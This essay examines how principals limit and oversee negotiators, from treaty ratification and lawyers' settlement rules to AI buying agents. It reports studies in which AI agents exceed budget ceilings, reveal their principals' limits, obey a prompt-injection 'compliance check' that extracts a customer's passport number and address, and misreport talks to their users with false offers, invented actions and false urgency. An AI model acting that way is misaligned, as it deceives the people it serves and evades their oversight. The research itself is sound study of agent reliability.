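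Another Dutch jurist, Cornelius van Bynkershoek, argued in 1737 that a treaty always needed the ruler's ratification, even if nobody had mentioned it. Szymański reports that this view had little influence until the American and French revolutions gave elected assemblies a part in making treaties. In the United States, the Senate kept the power to approve ratification. Once an assembly had to deliberate on a treaty, its approval could no longer be a formality. The assembly also usually hadn't written the envoy's instructions, so it had less reason than a king to feel bound by them.

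In 1936 the British lawyer J. L. Brierly wrote that a state had no legal or even moral duty to ratify, although it should not refuse lightly. States had gained a real right to refuse, but they could no longer rely on the signature of another state's envoy as they once had.

### Secret limits on a state's representative

The modern rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which came into force in 1980. Under Article 7, a state's representative normally produces a document called full powers, unless practice or other circumstances show that the states involved meant to do without it. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers do not need the document for any step in concluding a treaty. Ambassadors and delegates to conferences can adopt a text without it, but that exemption does not allow them to commit their states to the treaty.

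Under Article 8, an act by someone who lacks this authority has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. Such confirmation resembles ratification in private agency law.

Article 46 is one of two further articles that protect the other side from limits it could not see. A state cannot invalidate its consent to a treaty by showing that it breached its own law on who may conclude treaties, unless the breach was manifest and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. A breach is manifest only if it would be objectively evident to any state acting normally and in good faith.

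Under Article 47, if a representative ignores a specific restriction on his authority, his state's consent is still valid unless the other negotiating states were notified of the restriction before he gave that consent. Suppose a government privately orders its foreign minister not to accept compulsory arbitration, and he signs a treaty that includes it and takes effect on signature. The state is still bound. On the wording of the article, it would be bound even if the order had leaked to the other side, because a leak is not notification. In private law, by contrast, a seller who happened to learn the most that a buyer's agent was allowed to pay could not reasonably rely on the agent's signature to a higher price.

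A state that wants to decide after signing must make that clear to the other side. Under Article 14, ratification is needed if the treaty provides for it, if the negotiating states agreed on it, or if the representative signs subject to ratification. It is also needed if the representative's full powers show that the state intended to ratify, or if the state expressed that intention during the talks.

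The Convention covers treaties between states, but the EU has faced the same problem. In 1991 the Commission signed a competition enforcement agreement with the United States without the Council's approval. France went to the Court of Justice, which annulled the Commission's act in 1994 because the Commission had no power to conclude the agreement. But the Court also said that the agreement still bound the EU, which could be liable if the Commission failed to perform it. The Council approved the agreement the following year.

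### Agreeing in advance to accept a settlement

A mandate normally lets the principal consent before it knows the terms. American rules for lawyers restrict this when one lawyer settles several clients' claims together. Rule 1.8(g) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules requires each client to give informed consent after the lawyer has disclosed all the claims and each client's part in the settlement. The Model Rules are recommendations, but most states have adopted binding versions of them.

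New Jersey's Supreme Court applied its version in *Tax Authority, Inc. v. Jackson Hewitt, Inc.* (2006). The owners of 154 franchises in a tax-preparation chain claimed that the company had wrongly stopped paying them rebates. They hired one lawyer and agreed in writing that a weighted majority could accept a settlement for everyone. Each owner had one vote for every customer loan it had arranged that season. A majority approved a settlement in 2003, but 18 owners had still not signed by the court hearing, and one of them, The Tax Authority, appealed.

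The court held unanimously that clients cannot agree in advance to be bound by a majority vote on a settlement. A settlement binds a client only if that client accepts it after learning its terms. But the court applied this interpretation only to future cases, so the Tax Authority had to accept the settlement. It limited the ruling because the rule had been unclear, Jackson Hewitt had relied on the majority vote, and all the other franchises had settled and received their money. The Tax Authority's president had also helped negotiate the provisional terms and signed them.

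The rule can also defeat a mandate with a hard limit. In a 2004 Louisiana case, which the New Jersey court cited, two of six people contesting a will had authorised their lawyer to accept any sum larger than the will had left them. He accepted a settlement that met this condition, but the state's Supreme Court still found that he had broken the rule. A lawyer with only one client has more freedom, because the American Bar Association's commentary lets that client authorise the lawyer in advance to accept or reject an offer.

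Two law professors, Charles Silver and Lynn Baker, have argued for relaxing the rule that every client must consent to a settlement. As the court described their arguments in *The Tax Authority, Inc., et al., v. Jackson Hewitt, Inc., et. al*, getting everyone's consent takes time and money, reveals clients' private affairs to one another, and makes it harder for the defendant to end the dispute completely. The rule also lets a single client block the settlement or hold out for more, as Romania and Bulgaria did over the Canadian trade agreement.

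The American Law Institute proposed in 2010 letting clients agree in advance to accept the vote of a substantial majority, with a limited right to challenge the settlement's fairness in court. The proposal does not override Rule 1.8(g). Morgan (2012), in *Client Representation vs. Case Administration*, acknowledges the practical problems but concludes that the proposal does too little to protect the values behind the existing rule.

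The New York City Bar Association's *Aggregate Settlements* (2009) defends individual consent as protection against settlements that are too small or that divide the money unfairly, and treats this as more important than convenience. Courts have also said that a lawyer cannot loyally represent both the clients who want to settle and those who do not. Judges review class action settlements for fairness but do not normally review aggregate settlements.

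An unfair division is less likely if the clients fix their shares before they know the total. The franchise owners had done this with a formula based on each one's contribution to a loan reserve. A majority could still accept too little money, but it could not easily enrich itself at the others' expense. This made their agreement one of the better candidates for advance consent, although the rule made no exception for it.

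### Contracts made by software

An AI negotiator is not a legal person, so it cannot be an agent in the Restatement's sense. The Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every American state except New York has adopted, recognises contracts formed by two computer programs even if no individual knew about the programs' actions or the terms.

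Companies have found it hard to avoid responsibility for information their software gives people. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal treated it as part of the airline's website. This was a small claim for negligent misinformation, so it offers little guidance on contracts that an AI system has negotiated beyond its limits.

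The United Nations' trade law commission adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. In the guide to it, UNCITRAL (2025) describes automated systems as tools with no independent will or legal personality. Article 5 prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because no person reviewed what the software did. Article 7 then decides whose act it was:

- if the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding this, that procedure applies;
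- otherwise, the act belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose.

The guide lists evidence that may help identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The person need not have known in detail what the system was doing. An unexpected result alone does not change the answer, although an optional article lets states limit the other side's right to rely on surprising acts.

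Attribution does not settle every question about liability. The Model Law leaves mistakes and other defences to ordinary contract law, which Singapore's highest court applied to automated trading in *Quoine v B2C2*. It also leaves agency law in place, so if an employee uses an AI system to buy bearings for the pump company, a court may still have to decide whether the employee had authority to act for the company.

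The UN General Assembly recommended the Model Law to governments in December 2024, but it has no legal force until a legislature enacts it. The table applies the Model Law's approach to an AI buyer that the company runs itself.

| Situation | Human buyer | AI buyer |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer exceeds a ceiling that the seller did not know about | The contract binds the company if the buyer had apparent authority | The act belongs to the company because it used the system, so the contract will normally bind it |
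| The buyer exceeds a ceiling that the seller knew about | The company can refuse or ratify | The company has a good argument for refusing, but the result depends on contract law and any agreed procedure |
| The company wants its loss back | It can claim against the buyer | It can claim only against a person or firm, such as the software supplier |
| The company approves a signed contract afterwards | This may be ratification, if the company knew the material facts | There is usually nothing to ratify, because the act was already the company's own |

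A secret ceiling therefore protects the company even less when an AI does the buying. The seller does not have to show that the company made the software look authorised, because the company is responsible for the software it chose to use. The company also cannot sue the software for exceeding the ceiling. Any claim the company has against the software's supplier will depend on the contract between them, which the Model Law does not cover.

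A right of approval still works if the AI buyer can only send proposals that plainly need a person's agreement, because the seller then has no final offer to accept. But if the software can send a final acceptance, an internal rule that the director must approve it first will probably not help the company.

Companies can make their limits effective by contract, without waiting for new laws. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* describes a joint project with UNCITRAL to draft terms that companies could put in a framework contract or the rules of an online marketplace. Under such terms, two companies could agree that an AI buyer's acceptance is binding only below a stated price or after a named person has confirmed it. Signed payment mandates could let the seller check the buyer's authority before relying on it.

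A marketplace could also keep the ceiling secret and reject any contract above it. The limit would then bind a seller who had never seen it, although the seller might discover it by submitting contracts at gradually lower prices until one was accepted.

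## Giving AI negotiators their instructions in advance

The pump company can set an AI buyer's $4.00 ceiling in three ways. It can put the ceiling in the *prompt*, the written instructions given to a language model. It can have ordinary software inspect every contract and block any that costs more. Or it can sign a digital credential stating the limit, which the seller or a payment company checks before accepting the order.

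| Form | What it can contain | What happens at $4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Hard limits and objectives | The agent should refuse, but may sign anyway |
| Limit in code | Hard limits | The company's own software blocks the contract |
| Signed credential | Hard limits | The seller or payment company rejects the order |

An objective such as "get good delivery terms" can only go in the prompt, because conventional software cannot judge what counts as good. But when a ceiling is set in the prompt, one model has to interpret it, do the arithmetic and resist the seller's arguments. A ceiling set in code still holds if the model fails at any of these.

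A credential also helps the seller, who otherwise has to guess from job titles and past orders whether a buyer is authorized to agree to a price. Anthropic has explored having users sign a document that confirms an agent's task and rules, according to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report based on unnamed sources.

### From the user's consent to the shop's receipt

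A public specification for signed mandates already exists for payments. In 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which is meant to let AI agents buy things for people. Its part on permission, *Agent Authorization*, assumes that even a well-behaved agent is unpredictable and therefore needs tighter limits than a human user.

The process begins with what the specification calls mandate delegation:

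1. The agent drafts the terms it wants the user to authorise.
2. A "trusted surface" shows her the draft. This could be a separate part of the app that runs on ordinary code.
3. If she consents, the system creates a signed mandate and passes it to the agent.
4. The agent stores the mandate until it needs it.

The agent therefore writes the first draft of its own instructions, as the European Commission often does for the Council's approval. A user who only clicks "agree" has authorised the instructions but contributed little to them.

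A mandate in AP2 can be closed or open. A closed mandate covers one particular transaction. If the user signs it herself, she has already seen the item, the shop and the price, so her signature serves as a ratification. An open mandate comes before the transaction exists. It lists constraints and identifies the one agent that may use it. An example in the specification lets an agent buy one pair of limited-edition gold sneakers, in a women's size 9, from one named shop within an hour.

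The next stage, action authorisation, takes place when the agent is ready to buy:

1. The "verifier", such as the shop, asks the agent to prove that it has permission.
2. The agent chooses a suitable mandate. If it is open, the agent adds the details of the transaction and signs them with its own cryptographic key.
3. The verifier checks the signatures, confirms that the agent has not altered anything the user fixed, and tests the purchase against every constraint.
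4. The verifier returns a signed receipt that records success or failure.

If the verifier's software does not recognise a constraint, it must treat the purchase as failing that constraint. This prevents an agent from getting around a limit because a shop's software is out of date. The verifier may then ask the user to approve the purchase directly, which amounts to a request for ratification.

After a successful purchase, AP2 requires the agent to narrow the open mandate, often so far that nobody can use it again. Otherwise an agent with permission to buy one pair of sneakers might buy ten. Because the agent does the narrowing, this safeguard depends on how well the software around the model is built.

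A verifier can rely on the signatures only as far as it trusts the organisation behind them. In one version of the system, the verifier trusts an outside issuer that has given the user a digital credential, which she can use to authorise many different agents. In the other, the verifier trusts the company that provides the agent. This is simpler, but each shop has to decide which providers to trust. The provider must also keep its signing key out of the agent's reach, since an agent that could use the key could sign its own instructions.

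A completed chain of signatures gives the verifier good evidence that the user consented to certain terms and chose this agent, and that the purchase meets every constraint. It does not prove that she read the terms or that the agent looked for a better offer. If the pump company signed an open mandate for 10,000 bearings at up to $4.00 each, orders at $3.60 and $4.00 would both pass.

A credential also can't easily keep a price ceiling secret. AP2 lets an agent reveal only the relevant part of a constraint, so the agent can show a shop that the shop is on the user's list without revealing the others. But a ceiling is a single number, and whoever checks the price against it has to see it. A company that wants to bargain would therefore prefer that a payment company check the price instead of the seller.

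### How often agents exceed their limits

Most tests of AI negotiators put the limit only in the prompt. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine language models bought and sold 50 products, including electronics, cars and homes. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself. The buyer's prompt contained a budget and told the agent to reject any price above it. The researchers repeated each negotiation with five budgets, from 20% below the seller's wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price.

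GPT-4o-mini went over budget least often, in 0.36% of cases, and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B did so most often, in 11.76%. The models exceeded the budget only when it was below the retail price. At the lowest budget, no price could suit both sides, so the correct response was to walk away. The overall rates therefore depend partly on how many negotiations like this the researchers included. All nine models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to the best current models.

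Newer models do better when they can work out the limit with simple arithmetic. In Liang and Xu's supply contracts, only the weakest class of models often accepted loss-making terms. The prompts gave the profit formulas, and agents had to calculate where a contract would start to lose money, which should be harder than following a written ceiling of $4.00.

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder test, TERMS-Bench, which puts each agent through 1,800 price negotiations. Software fixes how the other side behaves, so an unusual opponent cannot explain an agent's mistakes. In some negotiations, no price is acceptable to both sides. The test records whether an agent makes an invalid move, names a price outside the permitted range or accepts a deal worse than its limit. Among the 13 agents, those built on frontier models closed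 nearly all the possible deals but still differed in how well they followed the rules.

Liu tested more complicated mandates in SovereignNegotiation-Bench, with 17 open models acting for a simulated person. Depending on the model, 1% to 26% of negotiations ended below the person's absolute limit. In 2% to 23%, the agent accepted an offer it should have asked about first or shared a protected document without permission. For 15 of the 17 models, these failures to ask were more common than breaches of the absolute limit. A mandate that relies on the agent to recognise when to ask the person may therefore be less reliable than one that sets a single numerical limit.

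Another weakness of a prompt is that the model also reads the other side's messages as text, so the other side can write something that looks like an instruction, a trick known as *prompt injection*. In one of Liu's negotiations, the other side sent a fake compliance check demanding a customer's passport number and home address, and the agent supplied both. The models complied with such instructions in 5% to 57% of cases. False deadlines and invented company policies, both familiar tactics against human negotiators, had no significant effect on how faithfully the models served the person they represented.

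Liu also tried to prevent breaches in one model, Qwen3.5-9B. Adding a checklist of an agent's duties to the prompt did not significantly change the share of negotiations that the model handled correctly without a breach. A guard written in code stopped nearly all unauthorized agreements, but it did not significantly raise the share of faultless negotiations because the model kept revealing things it should have kept secret. Another set of instructions, borrowed from an earlier benchmark, reduced breaches, but the model reached agreement in only 26% of negotiations, down from 59%, and its share of faultless negotiations fell by seven percentage points.

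This evidence comes from only one fairly small model, but the result for the code guard should carry over to others. Code that blocks a signature works the same way whatever the model, and it does not stop the model from talking.

### An agent that tells the seller its ceiling

An agent that never breaks its limit can still make the limit nearly useless by revealing it. In another of Liu's negotiations, an internet provider offered a customer a credit of $140. Her agent used the model with the best overall score in the test. It asked for $165 but added that she would file a complaint unless the two sides agreed on at least $145. The provider offered $145, and the agent accepted.

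Liu measured the effect of stating the principal's limit, using a simple program that bargained by fixed rules. On average, the program won 70% of the possible gain above the limit. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit and changed nothing else, it won nothing. Two language models also did worse when Liu's software added the sentence to their first message. In the negotiations that reached agreement both with and without the sentence, and where the model had not revealed the limit on its own, the gain fell by about 30 percentage points.

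These losses are probably larger than an agent would suffer today, because the simulated opponent always offered exactly the agent's limit after learning it, while real AI negotiators often fail to use such information. But the models stated their limits in 2% to 80% of negotiations, which would give real opponents opportunities to take advantage.

Zhu and colleagues saw a similar problem with AI buyers. Their prompts told the buyer not to reveal its budget unless necessary, but sellers often asked for it early on and many buyers answered. Sellers then based their offers on that figure, even when it was above the retail price, and some buyers paid more than retail while staying within budget.

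Even without such a disclosure, a generous ceiling seems to make an agent bargain less hard. As the budget rose, buyers in the same experiment tended to accept any offer below it, although their instructions were always to get the lowest possible price. The average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller with the highest budget than with the lowest. The model apparently treated the ceiling as a sign of what the user was happy to pay.

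A company that enforces its price ceiling in code can leave that limit out of the agent's prompt. It might tell the agent to aim for $3.70 while its software blocks anything above $4.00. The agent cannot leak a limit it hasn't been given, and it has less reason to settle for $3.95. But it may spend a long time negotiating a contract at $4.05 that the software then rejects.

### Does it matter how the agent bargains?

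An agent that stays within its limits can still do well or badly. Zhang and colleagues measure this by the share of the available gain it wins. Suppose the bearing manufacturer would accept as little as $3.60 and the pump company would pay up to $4.00, leaving 40 cents to divide. At $3.90 the buyer's agent has won 10 cents, or 25%, and at $4.00 it has won nothing, although it has obeyed its mandate in both cases.

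Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether people could influence this share through their instructions. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then traded on the office messaging system without asking for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later exchanged the goods.

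Anthropic also ran three unofficial copies of the market. In two of the four markets, it randomly assigned each employee's agent either Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more on average, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. These are large differences in a market where the median price was $12. The same broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

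Employees who asked for aggressive bargaining got no detectable benefit from it. They were not significantly more likely to sell their things, and they did not pay significantly less for what they bought. Their items sold for about $6 more, but nearly all of that gap was accounted for by the asking prices they had given in their interviews, which were about $26 higher.

The study was too small to show that such instructions do nothing. Anthropic estimates that aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others, but the published figures imply a 95% range from about $3 less to $4.50 more. That range includes a saving as large as the one from having the better model. Employees were assigned models at random but chose their own instructions, so those who chose aggressive instructions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

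### When a number in the prompt decides who gains

Liang and Xu seem to have found the opposite, since the patience figures in their prompts explained 90% of the differences in how buyer and seller divided the gain. These figures were *discount factors*, the share of a deal's value that remains after each extra round of talks. With a factor of 0.9, a dollar agreed in the next round is worth 90 cents now.

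A classic model of bargaining, published by Ariel Rubinstein in 1982, explains why the figure matters so much. The two sides take turns making offers, and each offers the other just enough to make waiting pointless. If the buyer goes first, with a discount factor of *b* against the seller's *s*, the buyer's share of the gain is

(1 − *s*)/(1 − *b*·*s*)

With both factors at 0.9, the formula gives the buyer 53%. Changing the buyer's factor to 0.8 in its prompt reduces that share to 36%. Language models do not follow the formula exactly, and the buyer in Liang and Xu's experiments also had private information about demand. Liang and Xu found that the best setting depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling, so a company cannot assume that the highest number is best.

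A person's patience reflects what she loses from delay, but a company can give its AI agent a level of patience unrelated to the company's own losses from delay. The company still bears those losses if the agent holds out too long. In the experiment, the agents took an average of 2.98 rounds to agree, compared with the 1.25 the theory predicts. Under the experiment's patience figures, this delay destroyed between 21% and 34% of the possible gain.

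The two studies conflict less than they appear to. An agent told to "negotiate hard" can change its manner and still accept the same prices. A discount factor changes which offers the agent should accept, and in Liang and Xu's experiments both sides knew the figures, so it also changed what the other agent could demand. The higher asking prices in Project Deal fit this explanation, since they were also numbers in the instructions and were accompanied by higher sale prices. But this evidence is weak, because people may have asked more for better goods.

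The 90% also depends partly on the experiment's design, because a factor explains more of the variation if the experiment varies it more. That part of the analysis did not include which company made the model, which also mattered. When copies of the same model negotiated with each other under the same kind of prompt, the buyer got an average of 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. A firm that chose a model for its subscription price could therefore change its contract terms substantially without intending to.

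In another experiment, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) had different people write prompts for the same model. According to Liang and Xu, the differences between these people carried over into the results and were even amplified. Anthropic acknowledges that its own finding is somewhat in tension with this work, in which people's demographic characteristics and the way they wrote prompts both affected how well their agents did. A whole prompt contains much more than a label such as "aggressive". It may specify what to open with, when to concede and what to mention, and people make these choices even when they are unaware of them.

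Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) repeated the comparison under more controlled conditions. Employees at six offices each brought a book to give away, and their agents traded the books. The researchers then re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again made more difference than the instructions. But according to 凤凰网, agents told to be tough did slightly better, which suggests that instructions may have a small effect that takes many negotiations to detect.

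The practical lesson for a company is to focus on choosing a model and on the prices and priorities it gives the agent. Telling the agent to be tough seems to help little.

### Goals leave the means to the agent

Instructions also affect how honestly an agent behaves. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis and colleagues asked people to report the result of a die roll and paid them more for higher numbers. About 95% of those who reported it themselves were honest.

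Some participants had a machine report their die rolls for them. About three-quarters of those who wrote rules for what it should report for each possible roll remained honest. Others set only a goal, on a scale from accuracy to profit, and fewer than one in five chose full honesty.

Someone who moves a slider towards profit gets the same money as someone who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6", but without having to spell out the lie. The task involved no bargaining, and the machine was much simpler than a language model, so the percentages do not apply to negotiations. The temptation to set a goal without saying how to reach it does apply, because "get the best price you can" is a common instruction. A seller's agent could pursue that goal by inventing a rival buyer, and the seller might never learn of it.

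An agent may also invent things when nobody has anything to gain. In Project Deal, one agent explained a slow reply by claiming it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects the model was playing the part of a person chatting online.

A principal's prompt can forbid an agent to make false statements, but code cannot enforce this as it enforces a price, because checking a claim means comparing it with the facts. Liu designed a method for another AI model to judge the claims that agents make to the other side, but the published results do not use it. The available compliance figures therefore cover prices, permissions and secrets much better than honesty.

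### Obeying the limit without knowing the wish

In Project Deal, an AI agent bought one employee a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had judged his taste correctly and broken no instructions, but a person would probably not have bought a second one. The interview before trading was too short to cover everything a buyer takes for granted, and nobody could correct the agent once trading began.

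Project Swap measured the gap between people's preferences and their AI agents' understanding of them. Participants ranked ten books, and their agents ranked the same books after a five-minute chat. The agent agreed with its principal about which book was better in 61% of pairs. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, though random guessing would get 50%. Of the 45 possible pairs, the agent got about 27 right, compared with the 22 or 23 expected by chance.

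The agents traded well with the information they had, but Anthropic concludes that the market fell short mostly because they had too little information about the participants. A stricter mandate would not have solved this, because an agent can't follow a ban on bad trades if it can't tell which trades are bad. A longer interview, or a record of what each participant had already read, would probably have helped more.

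凤凰网 reports that the more cooperative agents also deliberately accepted books their principals had ranked lower, so that every agent could return with a book. The participants may have wanted this, since the event was meant to send everyone home with something to read. A company buying bearings would be less likely to want its agent to pay more so that the seller could meet a sales target.

A principal would find such generosity hard to notice. Employees in Project Deal rated the fairness of their deals, where 4 out of 7 meant fair to both sides, at 4.05 when Opus negotiated and 4.06 when Haiku did. Of the 28 people whom each model represented once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred the deals Opus made and 11 preferred Haiku's, a difference that could easily be chance. People who see only their own results have little to compare them with, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that an agent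 pursued their wishes.

Knowing that an AI negotiator followed its instructions perfectly doesn't tell us much about how far the company it represents shaped the contract. One pump company may urgently need a delivery while another has a full warehouse. If both tell an AI buyer only to stay below $4.00, the AI has no reason to negotiate different contracts for them.

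## Approving the terms AI negotiators bring back

The pump company could also leave its AI buyer free to negotiate and have the purchasing director read every contract before it becomes binding. She would receive the proposed terms with a message explaining them, usually written by the AI buyer itself. The AI buyer might write that $4.10 is the seller's final price, that nobody else can deliver in three weeks and that the offer ends on Friday. The director would therefore depend on the AI buyer for much of the information she needs to judge its work.

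The terms would not confirm most of these claims. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* counts a result as verifiable only if evidence outside the model's account can confirm it. It also warns that a button that lets a person take over does not prove that the person is in control.

People may not notice a poor result without outside evidence. In Project Deal, employees did not notice when a weaker model got them worse deals. The law requires a principal to know the material facts before she ratifies an unauthorised contract, but an AI buyer can influence which facts reach her.

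### Negotiating for a user who must consent

*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI negotiators behave when they have to report to someone. The researchers ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models. In half of them, one agent had a principal, whom the researchers call the user, and in the other half neither agent did. The same model always negotiated for both sides.

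In some games, the two sides negotiated a single price, such as the price of a used car or a bicycle. In others, they split $100 or divided food, water and firewood for a camping trip. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the user.

Agents without a user found their principal's preferences in the prompt. Agents with a user had to ask, and the user could influence the result at three points:

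1. Before the talks, the user gave the agent guidance.
2. During the talks, the agent could consult the user in private.
3. When the agent wanted to accept an offer, the user had to consent. If the user refused, the talks continued.

The user never saw the messages between the two agents. But the researchers' software attached the exact terms to each request for consent, so the user did not have to rely only on what the agent wrote.

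Two further versions used a scripted user. The passive user passed on its preferences word for word at the start, answered every later question with "I'll leave it to you" and approved every deal. The opening-only user gave real guidance before the talks and then behaved like the passive one.

| User | Change in payout | Negotiations with misconduct towards the user | Negotiations with misconduct towards the other side |
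|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.6% |
| Passive | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Opening-only | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Active throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

Approval by someone who always agreed did not increase the payout. About half of the gain from an active user came from the opening conversation alone. Agents without a user already knew the same preferences, so this conversation must have helped in some way other than conveying them. In a published transcript, the user gave its agent advice on how to bargain, which agents without a user did not get. It suggested opening by asking for all the firewood and most of the food, and giving up water first.

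The advice mainly increased the share taken from an opponent who had no user. Payouts rose by 36% in a simple sale and by 26% when the two sides split $100, but hardly changed in the two games where both sides could gain by trading things they valued differently. If both sides in the $100 game had an active user, they could not both get more than before.

Agents with a user also bargained for longer, making an average of 5.0 offers compared with 2.9 for agents without one. They were more likely to present a flexible wish as a fixed limit, doing so in 17% of negotiations compared with 3%. One user described a goal as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable". Pan and colleagues do not count this as misconduct, because it can be a legitimate tactic. Presenting wishes this way had little connection with how much the user gained.

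### What agents told their users

The most common misconduct towards users was misreporting: giving the user false information about the talks or leaving out an important alternative. It occurred in 13.0% of negotiations with an active user. In 3.3%, agents claimed to have done something they had not done, and in 2.5% they pressed the user with false urgency.

Misreporting rates varied widely by model. Claude Haiku 4.5, the oldest Anthropic or OpenAI model tested, misreported in 46.0% of its negotiations, while GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 1.3%. Claude Sonnet 5, though newer than Haiku 4.5, still misreported in 15.1%.

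These rates come from another AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which checked the transcripts for each kind of misconduct. Its labels agreed fairly well with those of one of the researchers, who had labelled 20 negotiations by hand. It did not assess how serious each case was, so the 13.0% includes some false statements that may have made no difference to the user.

Two of the published transcripts show what an approver can and cannot discover. In the first, the agents were dividing hats, books and a ball. The other side offered the user both hats, but the user's agent reported an offer of both hats and the ball. The user told the agent to accept. The software then attached the real terms to the request for consent. The agent's private notes show it had recognised its mistake, but the agent told the user that "the system" was asking about a different allocation. The user saw that the real terms were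 worth six points instead of seven, and refused.

The second transcript comes from the game of splitting $100. The user told its agent to offer $42, and to accept the other side's demand for $43 only if that failed. The agent promised to do this, then accepted $43 without offering $42. It reported that the other side had "held firm at $43", and the user approved.

The attached terms did not help this time, because the agent reported the price accurately but gave a false account of how it had reached it. The other side's user had told their agent to settle for $41 if necessary, so an offer of $42 would probably have succeeded. A ratifier in this position can refuse $43 but has no reason to. The user lost only a dollar, but their instruction had no effect on the terms, and they never found out.

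A record of the talks could have exposed the second false report, but agents were no more honest when Pan and colleagues let users read the messages between them. Misconduct towards users was 13.9%, compared with 13.4% in similar runs without the record, and payouts did not rise. A company that wants to use such a record may therefore need software to check the agent's claims against it, instead of expecting the director to read both.

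### What the right to refuse added

Pan and colleagues do not report how often users refused a deal. The published transcripts contain two refusals, far too few to estimate a rate. The rate would in any case reflect the user's prompt, under which missing a target was not enough reason to refuse. The scripted users could not refuse.

The researchers also tested four of the models in a smaller set of runs, with and without the consent step. An active user raised payouts by 24.0% with the step and 22.5% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The power to reject a deal therefore accounted for little or none of the measured gain. Nearly all of it came from what users told their agents, since they could give guidance and answer questions in both versions.

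This is a point in favour of instructions, although the games offered few chances for a veto to help. Under the researchers' scoring, almost no agreement in three of the seven games could leave the user worse off than having none. A company may keep a right of approval mainly to prevent a rare disaster, and the average payout from games without disasters is weak evidence of how well approval does that.

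The prospect of refusal also had no clear effect on these AI agents, although it sometimes influences the Commission. The agents did about as well when nobody could refuse their deals as when somebody could. But each negotiation was a separate game, so the agents, unlike the Commission, would not deal with their approver again.

Removing the consent step also reduced misconduct towards users from 13.4% to 4.3%. An agent that has to describe a deal and ask for consent has one more chance to describe it wrongly, so the drop does not show that approval makes agents dishonest. Without a consent step, users hear fewer false statements but cannot reject a bad contract.

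Having an active user seemed to make agents treat the other side worse. Misconduct such as misstating earlier offers or inventing deadlines roughly doubled, and longer talks explained about a third of the increase. Agents that behaved badly did not earn more for their users, so a company cannot detect the misconduct by looking at prices.

### Users who never get tired

A language model playing a user reads every request and has a set value for each hat. In these games it also had only a few numbers to check. A purchasing director reading a 40-page supply contract, with thirty other drafts waiting, might catch a smaller share of the false statements.

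A real person might also catch things that a simulated user could not. The employee whose agent bought him a second snowboard in Project Deal would have seen immediately that he already had one. A simulated user has only the information researchers put in its prompt, so reading the terms cannot remind it of something relevant that they left out. Such reminders are one of the main reasons for asking a person to approve a contract, and an experiment with simulated users leaves them out.

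Simulated users are not always consistent either. In another published transcript, an agent told its user that a deal was worth 16 points, below the user's target of 19, and recommended refusing it. The user weighed the risks at length in its private reasoning and concluded that it should consent, but its recorded decision was to refuse.

Pan and colleagues used two games and three of the agent models to check whether their results depended on which model played the user. In the game of splitting $100, payouts rose by 25% with GPT-5.6 Terra as the user and 11% with Claude Sonnet 5. In the bicycle sale, the gain was 15% with Terra and 20% with Sonnet. The rate of misconduct towards users varied less, from 13.5% to 16.2% across three user models. The direction of the main findings therefore seems fairly robust for simulated users, but the 13.7% gain is not a forecast of what a real person would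 add.

### People who could edit each offer

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied 243 people who played in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a trade and the other two could accept or decline. Each player's bonus depended on how much they gained.

Each group played three games, with a different kind of AI help available in each:

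- an adviser suggested an offer or a reply, which the player could use, change or ignore;
- a coach commented on an offer or reply that the player had already drafted;
- a delegate made the offer or reply itself, and the player could not change or stop it.

Gemini 2.5 Flash provided all three. Players could decide on each turn whether to use it, and the others in their group could not tell whether they had.

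After the games, 44% of players said they would choose the adviser if they played again, 19% the delegate, 15% the coach and 21% no AI. One player who preferred the adviser wrote, "I also like that I still have full control."

The delegate nevertheless produced the best results. In an earlier study, groups without AI had achieved 54% of the highest possible total gain. Access to the delegate was associated with an increase of 8.4 percentage points. The adviser added 0.6 points and the coach 2.6, both too little to distinguish from chance. The delegate's advantage was statistically significant on its own (*p* = 0.033), but not after Zhu and colleagues corrected for testing three kinds of help (*p* = 0.10). The evidence is therefore suggestive, and slightly weaker because the comparison group came from an earlier study.

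Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how players used the AI's suggestions. Players consulted the adviser on only 55% of their offers, and changed 29% of the suggestions they received. About half of these changes made the trade smaller, which usually gave up some of the possible gain. The coach had even less influence, as players kept their original decision to accept or decline 96% of the time after hearing its comments.

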